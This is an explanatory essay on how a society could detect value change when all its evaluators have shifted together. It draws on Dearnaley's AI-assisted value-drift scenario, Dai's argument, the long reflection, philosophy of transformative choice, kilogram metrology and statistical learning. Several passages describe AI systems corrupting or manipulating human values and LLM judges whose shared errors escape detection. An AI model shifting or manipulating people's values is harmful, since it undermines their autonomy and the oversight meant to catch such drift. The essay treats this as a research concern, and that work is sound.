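# Detecting corrupted value change when the evaluators share the corruption

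## Evaluators whose values have changed together

People judge whether their values have improved or decayed by the values they hold at the time. If everyone's values have changed in the same direction, people will approve of the change whether it was good or bad, and nobody whose values stayed the same will be left to object. Much of the recent writing on this problem comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human wishes and values, because advanced AI might change those values faster and more uniformly than earlier technologies did. The problem can also arise more slowly without AI.

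Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes on alignment, has described how a society's values could change through steps it approves of. Combined into one sequence, his examples run roughly as follows. A society builds superintelligent AI and succeeds in making it want whatever the living population wants. Genetics and brain science advance quickly until people can edit human nature. They first remove the gene variants that dispose 2 to 4 percent of them to psychopathy (Dearnaley assumes for the sake of argument that such variants explain it), and a large majority welcomes the change. Next they edit the human readiness to dehumanise an enemy, so that people feel it only towards groups that dehumanised others first. Later a craze for blue cheese takes hold, and people have the taste written into their genes and pass it to their children. Each time, the AI helps and then updates its picture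 of what people want, and the edited population decides on the next edit.

At every step, a majority of the people alive just before the change endorses it after reflection. But if the founders were shown the end state and given time to understand it, they would reject it, along with everything past some fairly early point. They might struggle to say where that point is, which Dearnaley compares to the old puzzle of which grain you must remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap.

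Dearnaley compares the mechanism to a self-driving car that steers wherever a weather vane on its front points. Such a system might settle down, run off in one direction, swing back and forth, or wander. Wandering worries him most, because values can vary in many respects at once. A walk of 10,000 unit steps in random directions typically ends about 100 units from where it began, and in a space of many dimensions it will probably never come back. More cautious citizens would take shorter steps, but that would only delay the departure. Dearnaley thinks only some pull back towards the starting point could prevent it. He puts the chance of such a departure at roughly 50 percent, a personal estimate not based on a model.

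Commenters objected to the role Dearnaley gives the AI. One argued that learning should change only people's instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else, and that a superintelligent system would foresee the drift and hold their ultimate values fixed. Dearnaley answered that people cannot separate their values so cleanly and often want to want different things. Buyers of the drug Ozempic pay to weaken their own hunger, and many religious believers hope to change what they desire. Another commenter expected the drift to stop once people had resolved the inconsistencies in their morality. Dearnaley replied that values also change with fashion, as skirt lengths do, and that shared genes, which now pull culture back from extremes, would no longer do so once people could rewrite them. These replies establish that the drift could happen, but its likelihood depends heavily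 on whom the AI answers to, and Dearnaley assumes that it answers only to living people.

### The terms

A *value change* is any change in what someone holds to be good, right or worth wanting. The term is neutral because people may have reason to welcome some changes and resist others. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* makes this point about AI systems, which could do wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by blocking legitimate ones.

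*Corruption* is a change that makes values worse by some stated standard. The word means very little without that standard because, as Dearnaley wrote in a comment, *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, "one ethical system's corruption is another ethical system's improvement".

An *evaluator* is a person, group or system that judges whether a change in values was good or bad. The citizens in Dearnaley's story are evaluators, and so is their AI, but it takes its standard from them, so it can't provide an independent check on their judgment.

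A *shared shift* is a value change that moves all available evaluators in the same direction. In ordinary disagreement, some evaluators stay where they were. Suppose one valley in Dearnaley's society had refused all the editing. Even if its people were wrong about everything, they would find the new values strange and say so, and the majority would at least know there was an objection to answer. Dearnaley says he would worry less if humanity were spreading to other stars while its values changed, because separate colonies would drift in different directions and some would probably keep whatever the others lost. But he expects people to remake themselves much faster than they can settle other star systems. In the meantime, they share more and more of the same media and may soon share the same AI advisers.

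The valley would also serve as a *reference*, meaning anything outside the present evaluators that their values can be compared with. A charter written by the founders could be another. Last year's opinion poll would be a poor one, because in a slow drift this year's values are always close to last year's.

### Dai's argument of 2018

The question took its present form in alignment research in 2018, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI and philosophy, compared human values to machine learning systems. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of two weaknesses found in these systems. A system that learns from a limited set of examples tends to fail when its circumstances no longer resemble those examples, a change engineers call distributional shift. It also tends to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately found to fool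 it.

Another participant in the discussion asked what this added to the familiar point that people sometimes judge badly. Dai replied that the parallel suggested to him that people judge sensibly only within "a small, hard to define region" of possible situations and badly all around it, rather than failing only in rare, odd cases, like software with bugs. Nobody in the discussion measured the size of that region, so the parallel gives a reason to distrust human judgment but doesn't show how much to distrust it.

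Dai considered this pressing because a well-meaning AI could corrupt people's values. It might give them so much power, or such unfamiliar circumstances, that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do on a small scale. While trying to discover what people most want, it could in effect be searching for inputs on which their values go wrong. And someone might sincerely ask it for moral arguments and receive ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Caution does not solve the problem, because when the AI cannot settle a choice alone, every way of asking its user may risk changing the user's values. It must then either forgo a great deal of good or take that risk.

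Dai listed deliberate manipulation as a separate danger and thought attackers would have the advantage, because an AI trying to change someone's values can easily check whether it has succeeded. An AI protecting those values must tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would keep manipulators out, but it would also stop the person's own moral growth.

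Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought the parallel between people and image classifiers was weaker than it looked. He agreed that people's quick, intuitive value judgments would go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. But people can also reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know and don't know, and Shah expected this to warn them when they faced the moral equivalent of an adversarial example. He later added that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the ones they evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training images.

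Dai partly agreed, saying that explicit reasoning might converge on correct judgments given enough time and friendly discussion, though perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. Dai thought that reasoning is often wrong in the short and medium run, and that arguments can be adversarial examples too. Dai also accepted that intuition and reasoning check one another, since people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails when both err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or when one is so confident that it overrides the other. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases where people had already exploited this weakness in others, and doubted that the check would withstand stronger manipulation. Shah agreed on balance about arguments that persuade and mislead, but maintained his point about how well reasoning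 has generalized.

The exchange shows the same problem of a shared shift within one person. A person can use one faculty to correct another only while nothing has shifted both, and if something has, the person feels no confusion.

Another commenter doubted that there was anything to correct, asking how a value system could be mistaken about an unfamiliar case if it is itself the measure of right and wrong. Dai had no definitive answer, but he pointed out that people regard some of their values as more arbitrary than others. A value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain would have less claim on them than one they learned as children in familiar situations. He hoped philosophy could say how to extend the better-grounded values to strange cases. This depends heavily on the quality of the philosophy, which had become his main concern by 2026.

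### The long reflection and the Long Self-Correction

Philosophers concerned about humanity's distant future have proposed giving moral thought much more time. A *reflection process* is any procedure of learning, argument and reconsideration by which a person or society revises its values. The *long reflection*, an idea of William MacAskill and Toby Ord, is a reflection process for a whole civilisation. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then put off irreversible choices, such as settling the galaxy, until it had worked out what is worth doing. According to Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), the aim is a final answer about the best future for humanity, or failing that the answer an ideal process of reflection would converge on, or failing that the best available compromise. The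 effective altruism (EA) Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long this might take, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years.

MacAskill's case for patience starts from the moral errors that people share without noticing. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. People today probably make equally serious mistakes without seeing them, and even a very long delay to correct them would lose little of a future lasting billions of years. But patience helps only if reflection tends to remove shared errors without adding new ones. *Reading List Preview* points out that if everyone is wrong in the same way, whatever they devise to correct the error may contain it too.

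In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) objected to the word "reflection" because it suggests that people have only lacked the time to think. He thinks they cannot yet do this thinking reliably. He listed eight flaws that seemed hard to fix even with AI assistance or greater intelligence. Among them are that people are bad at philosophy and do not know it, that morality in practice works as a status game that discourages careful thought, and that flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead people. As evidence of overconfidence, he cited the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where people had tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own judgment for granted. One commenter thought fraud and bad incentives were enough to explain FTX. Dai hopes that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time and may continue to, provided that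 nobody gains the power to permanently derail the process.

Ord, replying in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, largely agreed and saw the two proposals as parts of one. He had meant the long reflection to continue the slow, untidy improvement that Dai described, through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society. He would now ideally give it thousands of years, and he preferred not to organise it formally because a formal structure might itself get stuck. Both men want the long reflection to happen before anyone builds superintelligent AI.

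Ord and Dai disagreed about what must come first. In his book, Ord puts existential security before the reflection. He means a state in which the risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects is low and stays low. Dai thinks humanity can reach that state only once the correction is largely complete. Even with protection against every other danger, the people reflecting might drift towards a wrong conclusion and fix it in place, or stop early because they all felt sure they had finished. Either would be a disaster of the kind existential security is supposed to exclude. Ord conceded that Dai could well be right about such traps, and that "remove the traps, then reflect" simplifies matters. He still thought it was roughly right to deal with the current dangers and build good defences before reflecting, because he expected the traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them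 and avoid them.

Ord's reply depends mostly on that expectation, and slowness does not obviously support it. A slow trap gives people time to act if they can see it, but in Dearnaley's story the slowness hides the trap, because each generation compares itself with the one before and finds little wrong. Ord can point to three thousand years in which people did escape terrible moral errors, though the same changes shaped the values of those who call them progress. One commenter thought most of this progress was superficial, arguing that wealth and machines had made slavery unnecessary, that publicity had rewarded kindness, and that the treatment of farm animals showed how little people's underlying values had changed. Ord's order looks reasonable if people can notice a shared shift while it is happening. Otherwise Dai's objection stands, and people need something outside their own judgment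 to compare it with.

There are several proposals for supplying an independent standard by which to judge changed values, or for managing without one. Archived records would preserve what people valued at an earlier date. Precommitment would bind later generations to earlier values, such as those of 2026. An unenhanced population would go without the technologies that were changing everyone else. In parallel reflection, several groups would consider the same moral questions separately. Deliberately protecting cultural diversity would keep many moral traditions alive. It may also be possible to judge a change in values by what caused it, whatever the people who have undergone it now think of the result.

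## What separates corruption from improvement

An archive or a separate population could show that values have changed, but showing that they have become worse requires a standard. Under the most natural standards, a change is good if the right person would endorse it, but these standards differ on who that person is.

- By the *earlier self's standard*, a change is an improvement if the person, judging by the values they held before it, would approve of the values they hold afterwards. It is corruption if they would reject them.
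- By the *later self's standard*, a change is an improvement if the person, judging by their new values, is glad of it. It is corruption if they regret it.
- By the *idealized self's standard*, a change is an improvement if a version of the person who knew all the relevant facts, and had reflected on them for longer, would approve of it. It is corruption if that version would reject it.

When a whole society changes, the earlier and later selves are the people alive before and after.

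These standards lead to different conclusions in two cases. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they have one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. They would gain new senses and immortal strength, but would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though only from cows and chickens. All their friends have already become vampires and love it. The friends say life has a meaning it never had before, but they can't explain it to a human. The other case is the abolition of slavery. Many people in slaveholding societies, including Aristotle, would have rejected the view of slavery that almost everyone holds now.

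### The earlier self

When someone's values change, people often side with the earlier self. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) describes a new teacher at a school full of jaded staff, who risks coming to care more about their acceptance than about teaching well. In a story by Derek Parfit, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a young Russian socialist is due to inherit a fortune. He fears what wealth will do to him, so he asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. If the teacher stopped caring about teaching well, or the Russian settled happily into his estate, many people would think something had gone wrong.

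But abolition was corruption by the same standard, at least if the slaveholders are the earlier selves. Enslaved people had every reason to favour abolition, so a count of everyone would probably have supported it where they outnumbered the free, as in Jamaica, but might not have where they were a minority. The result depends on who was in the majority, which has no bearing on whether slavery was wrong. More generally, the standard treats any lesson that overturns an old value as damage. A slaveholder might have avoided this by also valuing correction through good arguments, but then he would be judging the change partly by how it came about.

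The vampire case is difficult for a different reason. Paul argues that humans cannot know what being a vampire is like, so they cannot compare that life with their own. They may refuse out of ignorance, but if they accept on their friends' word, they are relying on vampires' preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects replies from critics, some of whom think that imagination and similar experiences can tell people more than Paul allows. For example, raising a much younger sibling can help someone imagine having a child. This reply works less well for extreme changes, such as gaining a new sense.

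### The later self

Both changes are improvements by the later self's standard, since the vampires are glad they changed and hardly anyone now regrets abolition. Abolition was an improvement, but almost any change that people had settled into would also count as one by this standard. If Paul's vampires drank human blood, they might be just as glad, and their change would still count as an improvement. Bringing slavery back would count too, if people had come to like it again.

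Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why being glad of a choice afterwards is weak evidence that the choice was right. She sets aside cases where the gladness is unreasonable, such as a drug that makes someone harm themselves badly and feel happy about it, and asks whether reasonable gladness is a better guide. A fourteen-year-old girl who has a child will love that child and be reasonably glad she had it. If she waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. She can expect to approve of either choice, yet Harman thinks it is clear that she should wait.

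Harman therefore rejects the principle that people should now prefer whatever they expect to prefer later, even for cases where the later preference will be reasonable and their judgment will be no worse. A similar principle might hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. But reasonable preferences depend on whom people love and who they have become, and both change.

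Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, disputes a premise of another of Harman's examples, that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, but agrees that later gladness cannot justify a choice by itself. Howard recalls an old clown of the Fratellini family who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard proposes considering the attitudes people would have in every relevant future. That includes futures in which nobody broke the boy's legs, and in those he would hardly have wished them broken.

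Comparing futures won't always show whether a change is corruption or improvement. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, examine the legal idea that an intervention is good if it leaves people better off in their own judgment. They conclude that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people may be happy whichever option they take.

### Contentment produced by the condition

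The clown's gratitude is close to what philosophers call an *adaptive preference*, a preference that has adjusted to the options a person has. The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose essay *Sour grapes* (2010, first published in 1982) uses the fable of the fox and the grapes as its model. The fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him. Yet if satisfying wants were all that mattered, he would lose nothing by being kept from them. Elster meant a process that people do not notice in themselves, so the term does not cover a Buddhist who deliberately trains away a desire.

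The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended the worry to poverty and oppression. People deprived all their lives may learn to want little and be satisfied with it. They may then report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant (LibreTexts, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Sen and Nussbaum concluded that a fair assessment must also look at what people are able to do and be. Contentment among enslaved people, which defenders of slavery claimed existed, would have been poor evidence of wellbeing even where it was real, because slavery itself could have produced it.

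But it would be a mistake to distrust every preference that has adapted to circumstances. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) considers a successful lawyer who loved fine food and art galleries and who now, with dementia, values colouring pictures and dancing to a stereo. These tastes aren't necessarily diminished, because people with few options may pay closer attention to the ones they have and find real value that a busy lawyer missed. Pettigrew warns against treating such preferences as the corrupted preferences of an enduring person, since they may belong to a new self who is as much a part of that person as the earlier selves were. He argues that dementia may make someone's beliefs about consequences less reliable, but that it is less plausible that it makes their values less legitimate.

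An adaptation can be a loss or a discovery, and the person's satisfaction looks much the same in both cases. One could ask people to appraise their own adapted preferences, but the conditions that shaped those preferences may also have shaped the appraisal.

### The idealized self

Appealing to an idealized self seems to avoid these mistakes. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people are slaves by nature, and a better-informed Aristotle would have had to give up that claim. The idea also fits how people ordinarily talk about error. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has treated a view of this kind as his best guess about what makes things valuable, gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a robot that feels nothing. Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew, so he is making a mistake by his own standards.

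Carlsmith nevertheless doubts that idealization gives a single answer. If people held their values in one place, like a goal programmed into a machine, one could add knowledge and intelligence while keeping the values fixed. But human values are a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits of thought. Nobody can require idealization to preserve a person's values, because it is supposed to work out what those values are. Nor can anyone check the result against an independent truth, because on this view there isn't one. Yet some ways of changing a person, such as brainwashing, clearly should not count as idealization.

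Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. People who have read it will say it revealed a more compelling way to live, while people who haven't may call it brainwashing. Judging the change by the standard of the altruist's idealized self requires deciding whether that self has read the book. The vampire case raises the same problem. Full knowledge of vampires would include what it is like to be one. If Paul is right that only vampires know this, the idealized human is already a vampire and will probably be glad, so the idealized self's standard gives the same answer as the later self's.

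Requiring full information does not settle which procedure to use. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate mirrored machines and cannot explain why to anyone with a smaller brain. He can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. What the being ends up valuing might also depend on the order in which it learned things, and no amount of facts would determine how much weight to give simple principles against strong intuitions.

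If people choose the procedure by their present attitudes, they may be torn about the choice, or may choose a procedure that keeps them ignorant forever. Having them choose by their idealized attitudes is circular, and a successful brainwashing would pass that test, because its victims would endorse it.

Carlsmith accepts that the candidates may still agree about much. Hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats, and that may be enough to call torturing cats a mistake. Most careful idealizations of most people may also agree that slavery is wrong, though nobody can run them to find out. There is much less reason to expect agreement about vampires. One commenter on his essay added that people with unsettled values lose very little by deferring to an idealized self, while people with firm convictions might give up something worth defending. Carlsmith concludes that people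 have to decide which of their possible selves to trust, and may reject even one on which every procedure converged.

### Whether values can be mistaken

All of this assumes that values can be mistaken. A commenter raised doubts about this with Wei Dai, and philosophers answer them differently depending on what they think value is.

For a moral realist, value judgments can be true or false, and some are true. Slavery was wrong even when nearly everyone accepted it, and abolition brought people's convictions closer to the truth. Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, distinguish such a change in convictions from a change in the values themselves. The Junkers G.38 was an excellent airliner in the 1930s and would be a bad one today. The experts who praised it were right at the time, and what makes an airliner good has changed since. A realist who applied this distinction to morals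 would have to ask whether people had been mistaken or their situation had changed.

Realists also have to show that people with different values really disagree. Klenk and van de Poel recall R. M. Hare's story of a missionary among cannibals who use their word for "good" to praise people who are brutal and rash. If the two sides apply the word by different rules, they may mean different things by it and so not contradict each other. Likewise, a society whose values had shifted might not be contradicting its ancestors. Even if realists can answer this, they will have explained what it would mean for everyone to be wrong but not how anyone could tell.

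People who ground value in idealized attitudes can say that a person's present values are mistaken when they differ from those the person would hold after idealization. Alfred's case is easy because he is wrong about a fact. When only values are in dispute, the answer depends on which idealization is chosen and is no more definite than that choice.

Constructivists hold that truths about value depend on what follows from the standpoint of someone who already values things. One of a person's values can therefore be wrong given the others. For example, a slaveholder is mistaken if he thinks nobody may seize his children and can find no relevant difference between them and other people's children. Constructivists disagree about how far this goes. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to respecting other people, so no consistent slaveholder could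 be right. Humeans such as Sharon Street think the outcome depends on what the person valued to begin with, and allow that a perfectly consistent tyrant might be making no mistake. On the Humean account, if a whole society's values changed thoroughly and consistently, the people who held the new values would have no error to find, although their ancestors could still reject the change.

### Choosing for a self with other values

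Someone who knows that a choice will change their values has to decide which values to base it on. Pettigrew faced this question when considering whether to adopt a child. On balance he preferred to stay childless, but he knew that he might prefer being a parent once he was one. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), which summarizes his book of the same name, he proposes treating a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the group, like the head of a university department where the job rotates. The present self may favour its own projects somewhat, but it owes something to future selves who will live with the result, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

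The book turns this into a calculation in which each self assigns each outcome a number for how much it values that outcome. The present self gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and takes the weighted sum of their values for each outcome. It then picks the option with the highest expected total, given how likely each outcome is.

In Pettigrew's example of Fernando, the right choice depends on how much weight his present and future selves get. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to now, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose his present self values giving at 10 and the portraits at 4, while his retired self values giving at 2 and the portraits at 9. With a weight of 0.6 on the present self, giving scores 6.8 and the portraits 6. With equal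 weights, giving scores 6 and the portraits 6.5.

Paul objects that this treats a person's future self like a stranger, and that it requires comparing strengths of preference between selves who may have no common scale. Susanne Burri's objection bears more directly on corruption. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one, which favours Fernando's gift. Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) contrasts Fernando with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should buy the portraits, and a slaveholder who expected to become an abolitionist should lean towards his present views.

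Pettigrew's theory allows further considerations, and Burri would add that morally better preferences deserve more weight. That would settle Fernanda's case only for someone who could already tell which of her preferences were better.

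## Why agreement among the evaluators cannot reveal a shared shift

Whatever standard people use to tell corruption from improvement, they can't apply it to a change they haven't noticed. People catch many of their mistakes by comparing notes with others, but this fails when the others have made the same mistake. For values, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can detect a change in their values only by comparing those values with something else.
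2. If they have only one another to compare with, they can learn only how their values differ.
3. A shift that moves everyone equally leaves those differences as they were.
4. The comparison therefore gives the same result whether or not the shift happened, so it is no evidence either way.

People can compare their values with what they remember of their earlier ones, but only if the shift has not altered those memories as well. The third premise describes an extreme case, since real shifts seldom move everyone equally. When some people's values move further than others', the group can detect the difference between them but not the movement they share.

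### Five evaluators on a ten-point scale

Suppose five people rate, from 1 to 10, how much they owe to strangers, and over twenty years each person's rating rises by two points. The highest and lowest ratings are still six points apart, and the gap between every other pair is also unchanged. If *a* and *b* are two people's ratings and *s* is the shift, then (*a* + *s*) − (*b* + *s*) = *a* − *b*. The person in the middle is still in the middle, and so still seems moderate.

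Suppose the founders also wrote a charter that puts the right answer at 5, and someone recorded how far each person was from 5 at the start.

| Evaluator | Rating before | Rating after | Gap from charter before | Gap from charter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 0 | +2 |
| D | 6 | 8 | +1 | +3 |
| E | 8 | 10 | +3 | +5 |

Every gap has changed by two points in the same direction, so something has moved. But the final gaps would be the same if the five people had not changed and the charter had dropped from 5 to 3, perhaps because its word for "duty" had come to mean something weaker. A single reference can show relative movement but not which side moved. A second reference with a different history would help, because if the gaps to it had changed by the same two points, the simplest explanation would be that the people had moved.

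Comparing evaluators catches errors they don't share. Developers often use language models to grade the work of other models, and Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, asked what we can learn about these judges without knowing the right answers. If two judges disagree about which tasks a model completed correctly, they can't both be perfect. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applied this reasoning to graders who compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. Their disagreements alone proved that two of them could not both be more than 46 percent accurate on each of the three possible verdicts. But the method "can never detect that classifiers agreeing in their answers are incorrect".

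### The kilogram and its copies

Metrologists, who study measurement, have faced this problem in practice. From 1889 until May 2019, a platinum-iridium cylinder called the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK) defined the unit of mass. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept it in a vault, eventually with six official copies. The IPK's mass was one kilogram by definition, so if it lost a little metal, the mass of everything else, as measured in kilograms, would increase.

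Davis (2003), in *The SI unit of mass*, reports that early checks encouraged false confidence. Between 1899 and 1911, the BIPM compared 25 prototypes, most of them national standards, using the average of a consistent group as its reference and leaving the IPK in its vault. Apart from one badly damaged cylinder, only two had changed by as much as 50 micrograms. From such results, the physicist Charles Guillaume extrapolated that the kilogram would stay stable to one part in 100 million, or 10 micrograms, for 10,000 years. But when the BIPM compared the official copies with the IPK itself between 1988 and 1992, most had gained about 50 micrograms relative to it over a century.

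Either the copies had become heavier or the IPK had become lighter. Nobody had a plausible mechanism for either, and Davis added that the whole collection might be drifting together. The copies could have changed for a shared reason, so the fact that they outnumbered the IPK did not show that the IPK was the one that had changed. The CGPM (1995), the intergovernmental conference responsible for the metric system, acknowledged the "fundamental impossibility" of drawing definite conclusions about long-term stability from these results.

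When the BIPM weighed the cylinders again in 2014, the gap between the IPK and its official copies had changed by only 1 microgram on average, according to *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015). But the same campaign revealed a shared shift in the ten working standards that the BIPM had used since 1992 to maintain its unit of mass. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reported that each had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms. The BIPM had noticed the standards drifting apart, but without the IPK for comparison, it had missed that they were all getting lighter. As a result, its working unit of mass was off by 35 micrograms.

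This time metrologists had good reason to think the working standards had changed rather than the IPK. The IPK still agreed with its six official copies and with another prototype that had sat unused elsewhere in Paris since the previous check. The working standards the BIPM had used most had also lost the most mass, which suggested wear.

Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. Laboratories measure mass against it with electromechanical balances or spheres of nearly pure silicon-28, as BIPM's *CIPM MRA Comparison Reports* describe. Their results differ, so a committee averages them. According to the CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), the IPK is now 12 micrograms below a kilogram, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms, so it may not have changed. The new definition also cannot settle the older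 puzzle by itself, because physicists chose the constant's value to match the IPK's mass shortly before the change.

### Evaluators who test one another

A balance can show only the differences between cylinders, but people can also judge one another's soundness. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) models a computer whose parts test one another. A working part always reports correctly on the part it tests, while a faulty part may report anything. The paper proves that if up to *t* parts may be faulty, the computer needs at least 2*t* + 1 parts to guarantee that the tests can identify every faulty one. With that many parts, a suitable arrangement of tests always succeeds.

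Suppose nine evaluators each judge the other eight, and an observer knows that at most four are corrupted by the standard of the values all nine used to hold. If four are corrupted, the five sound evaluators approve of one another and reject those four. In the worst case, the corrupted four approve of one another and reject the five, so the observer sees a camp of five and a camp of four. Everyone in a camp approves of everyone else in it, so each camp must be wholly sound or wholly corrupted, because a sound member would have rejected a corrupted one. Since at most four evaluators are corrupted, the camp of five must be sound, and the observer can trust its verdict on the rest. The observer doesn't need all 72 judgments, because 36 are enough if four suitably chosen colleagues judge each evaluator.

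If a fifth evaluator is corrupted, the observer may again see a camp of five and a camp of four with the same pattern of approval, but now the larger camp is corrupted. An observer who still assumes that at most four are corrupted will be confident, wrongly, that the four sound evaluators are the corrupted ones. If the observer allows for five, they cannot tell which camp is corrupted. Identifying five corrupted evaluators with certainty would take a group of at least eleven.

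If all nine evaluators are corrupted, they may all approve of one another, just as they would if all nine were sound. Preparata and colleagues noted the same ambiguity in a loop of parts where each part tests the next. If every test passes, either no part is faulty or every part is.

The judgments cannot establish the limit of four, so it has to come from outside the group. The worst case is also more likely with values than with circuits, because people whose values have changed in the same way tend to approve of one another without conspiring, while faulty circuits would rarely rate one another as sound so consistently. It is also optimistic to assume, as the model does, that sound evaluators never misjudge anyone.

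### A small trusted sample

Even when most evaluators are corrupted, a few who are known to be sound can show which judgments to trust. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) proves a statistical version of this. Suppose a fraction α of a large dataset is genuine and the rest could be anything, including data an adversary chose to mislead. If α is one half, the false data could be a copy of the genuine data shifted to one side, and no method could tell from the data alone which half was genuine.

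Even so, an algorithm can produce a short list of answers, roughly proportional to 1/α in length, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. False data can do little harm if they resemble the genuine data, and those that differ enough to do serious harm tend to form separate clusters. A small sample of verified data is then enough to identify the right answer. The number of verified points needed to choose among *m* candidates grows only with the logarithm of *m*, so doubling the list adds a fixed amount of checking.

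If five of nine evaluators were corrupted, one person known to be sound would be enough to show which camp to trust. Suppose instead that a million people answer a long survey about their values and only 200,000 of them have escaped corruption. The answers might fall into a handful of clusters, and a few dozen people known to be unaffected might show which cluster belonged to the 200,000. The evaluators would then have detailed answers from 200,000 people rather than a few dozen.

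The theorem assumes that a substantial fraction of the data is genuine, that the genuine data are not too widely scattered, that there are enough of them for the number of things measured, and that the verified points come from the same population as the genuine data. A shift shared by everyone in the survey breaks the first assumption. The million answers then contain no uncorrupted group to find, and the evaluators have only the trusted sample. Verification is also harder for values than for most data, because people who chose the trusted sample by their present values would choose people who agreed with them.

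Small corruptions can escape the method too. For estimating an average, the guaranteed error is at most a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α), where α is the fraction of the data that is genuine and σ measures how far genuine answers normally spread. If a fifth of the data is genuine, the bound is about 3.4σ times the constant, so a shift not much larger than ordinary disagreement might go unnoticed. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced rough lists, which made the final estimates rough, and that a more accurate list could reduce the error if it stayed short enough.

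### Independent grounds for doubt

The philosopher Katia Vavova has studied when people should doubt their own judgment. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), she imagines an experiment in which participants watch a video and then read data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the evidence for it overwhelming and goes home with a puppy for her grandmother. The experimenters then email her that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data in a particular way, but they cannot tell her which half she was in.

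The participant can't reassure herself by remembering how compelling the data were, because the priming would have made them seem compelling. Vavova's principle is that people with good independent reason to think they are mistaken about something should revise their confidence in it as far as they can. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief in question or on the evidence and arguments for it. The email gives her such a reason. Agreement from the other participants should not reassure her much, because they would probably have agreed if the experimenters had primed everyone. Vavova likewise argues that a lack of dissent does not remove the worry when everyone may share a bias.

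To apply the principle, people must set aside the belief they doubt and judge from what remains. Vavova accepts that if the doubt covers everything they believe, nothing remains to judge from, and the principle does not require them to revise their beliefs. A stricter rule would require people to find independent proof of their own reliability before trusting any belief, but nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once.

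In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova applies the point to morality. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped people's moral beliefs to help them survive and reproduce, so those beliefs are probably mistaken. Vavova replies that nobody can conclude that evolution led people away from moral truth without assuming something about what that truth is. Likewise, someone shown two sealed boxes and told nothing about their contents can't say how likely they are to hold the same sort of thing. People who may keep some moral assumptions, such as that pain is bad, can use them to correct their other beliefs, but people who may keep none can't get evidence that they are wrong. Vavova adds that this answers one argument against moral beliefs but doesn't show that they are true.

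A society whose values had all shifted might therefore have no reason to doubt them, and by Vavova's principle it would not be irrational to keep them. A partial shift leaves more room for correction. If people had come to care less about strangers but still valued honesty, they might object when they learned that someone had lied to them to cause the change.

Vavova also distinguishes evidence of error from the mere possibility of error. The experimenters might have been primed too, but unlike the participants they have no particular reason to think so. Similarly, a general warning that values can drift gives a society little to act on. It needs specific information, like the email, from a source that the shift has not affected.

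### Three conditions for a useful reference

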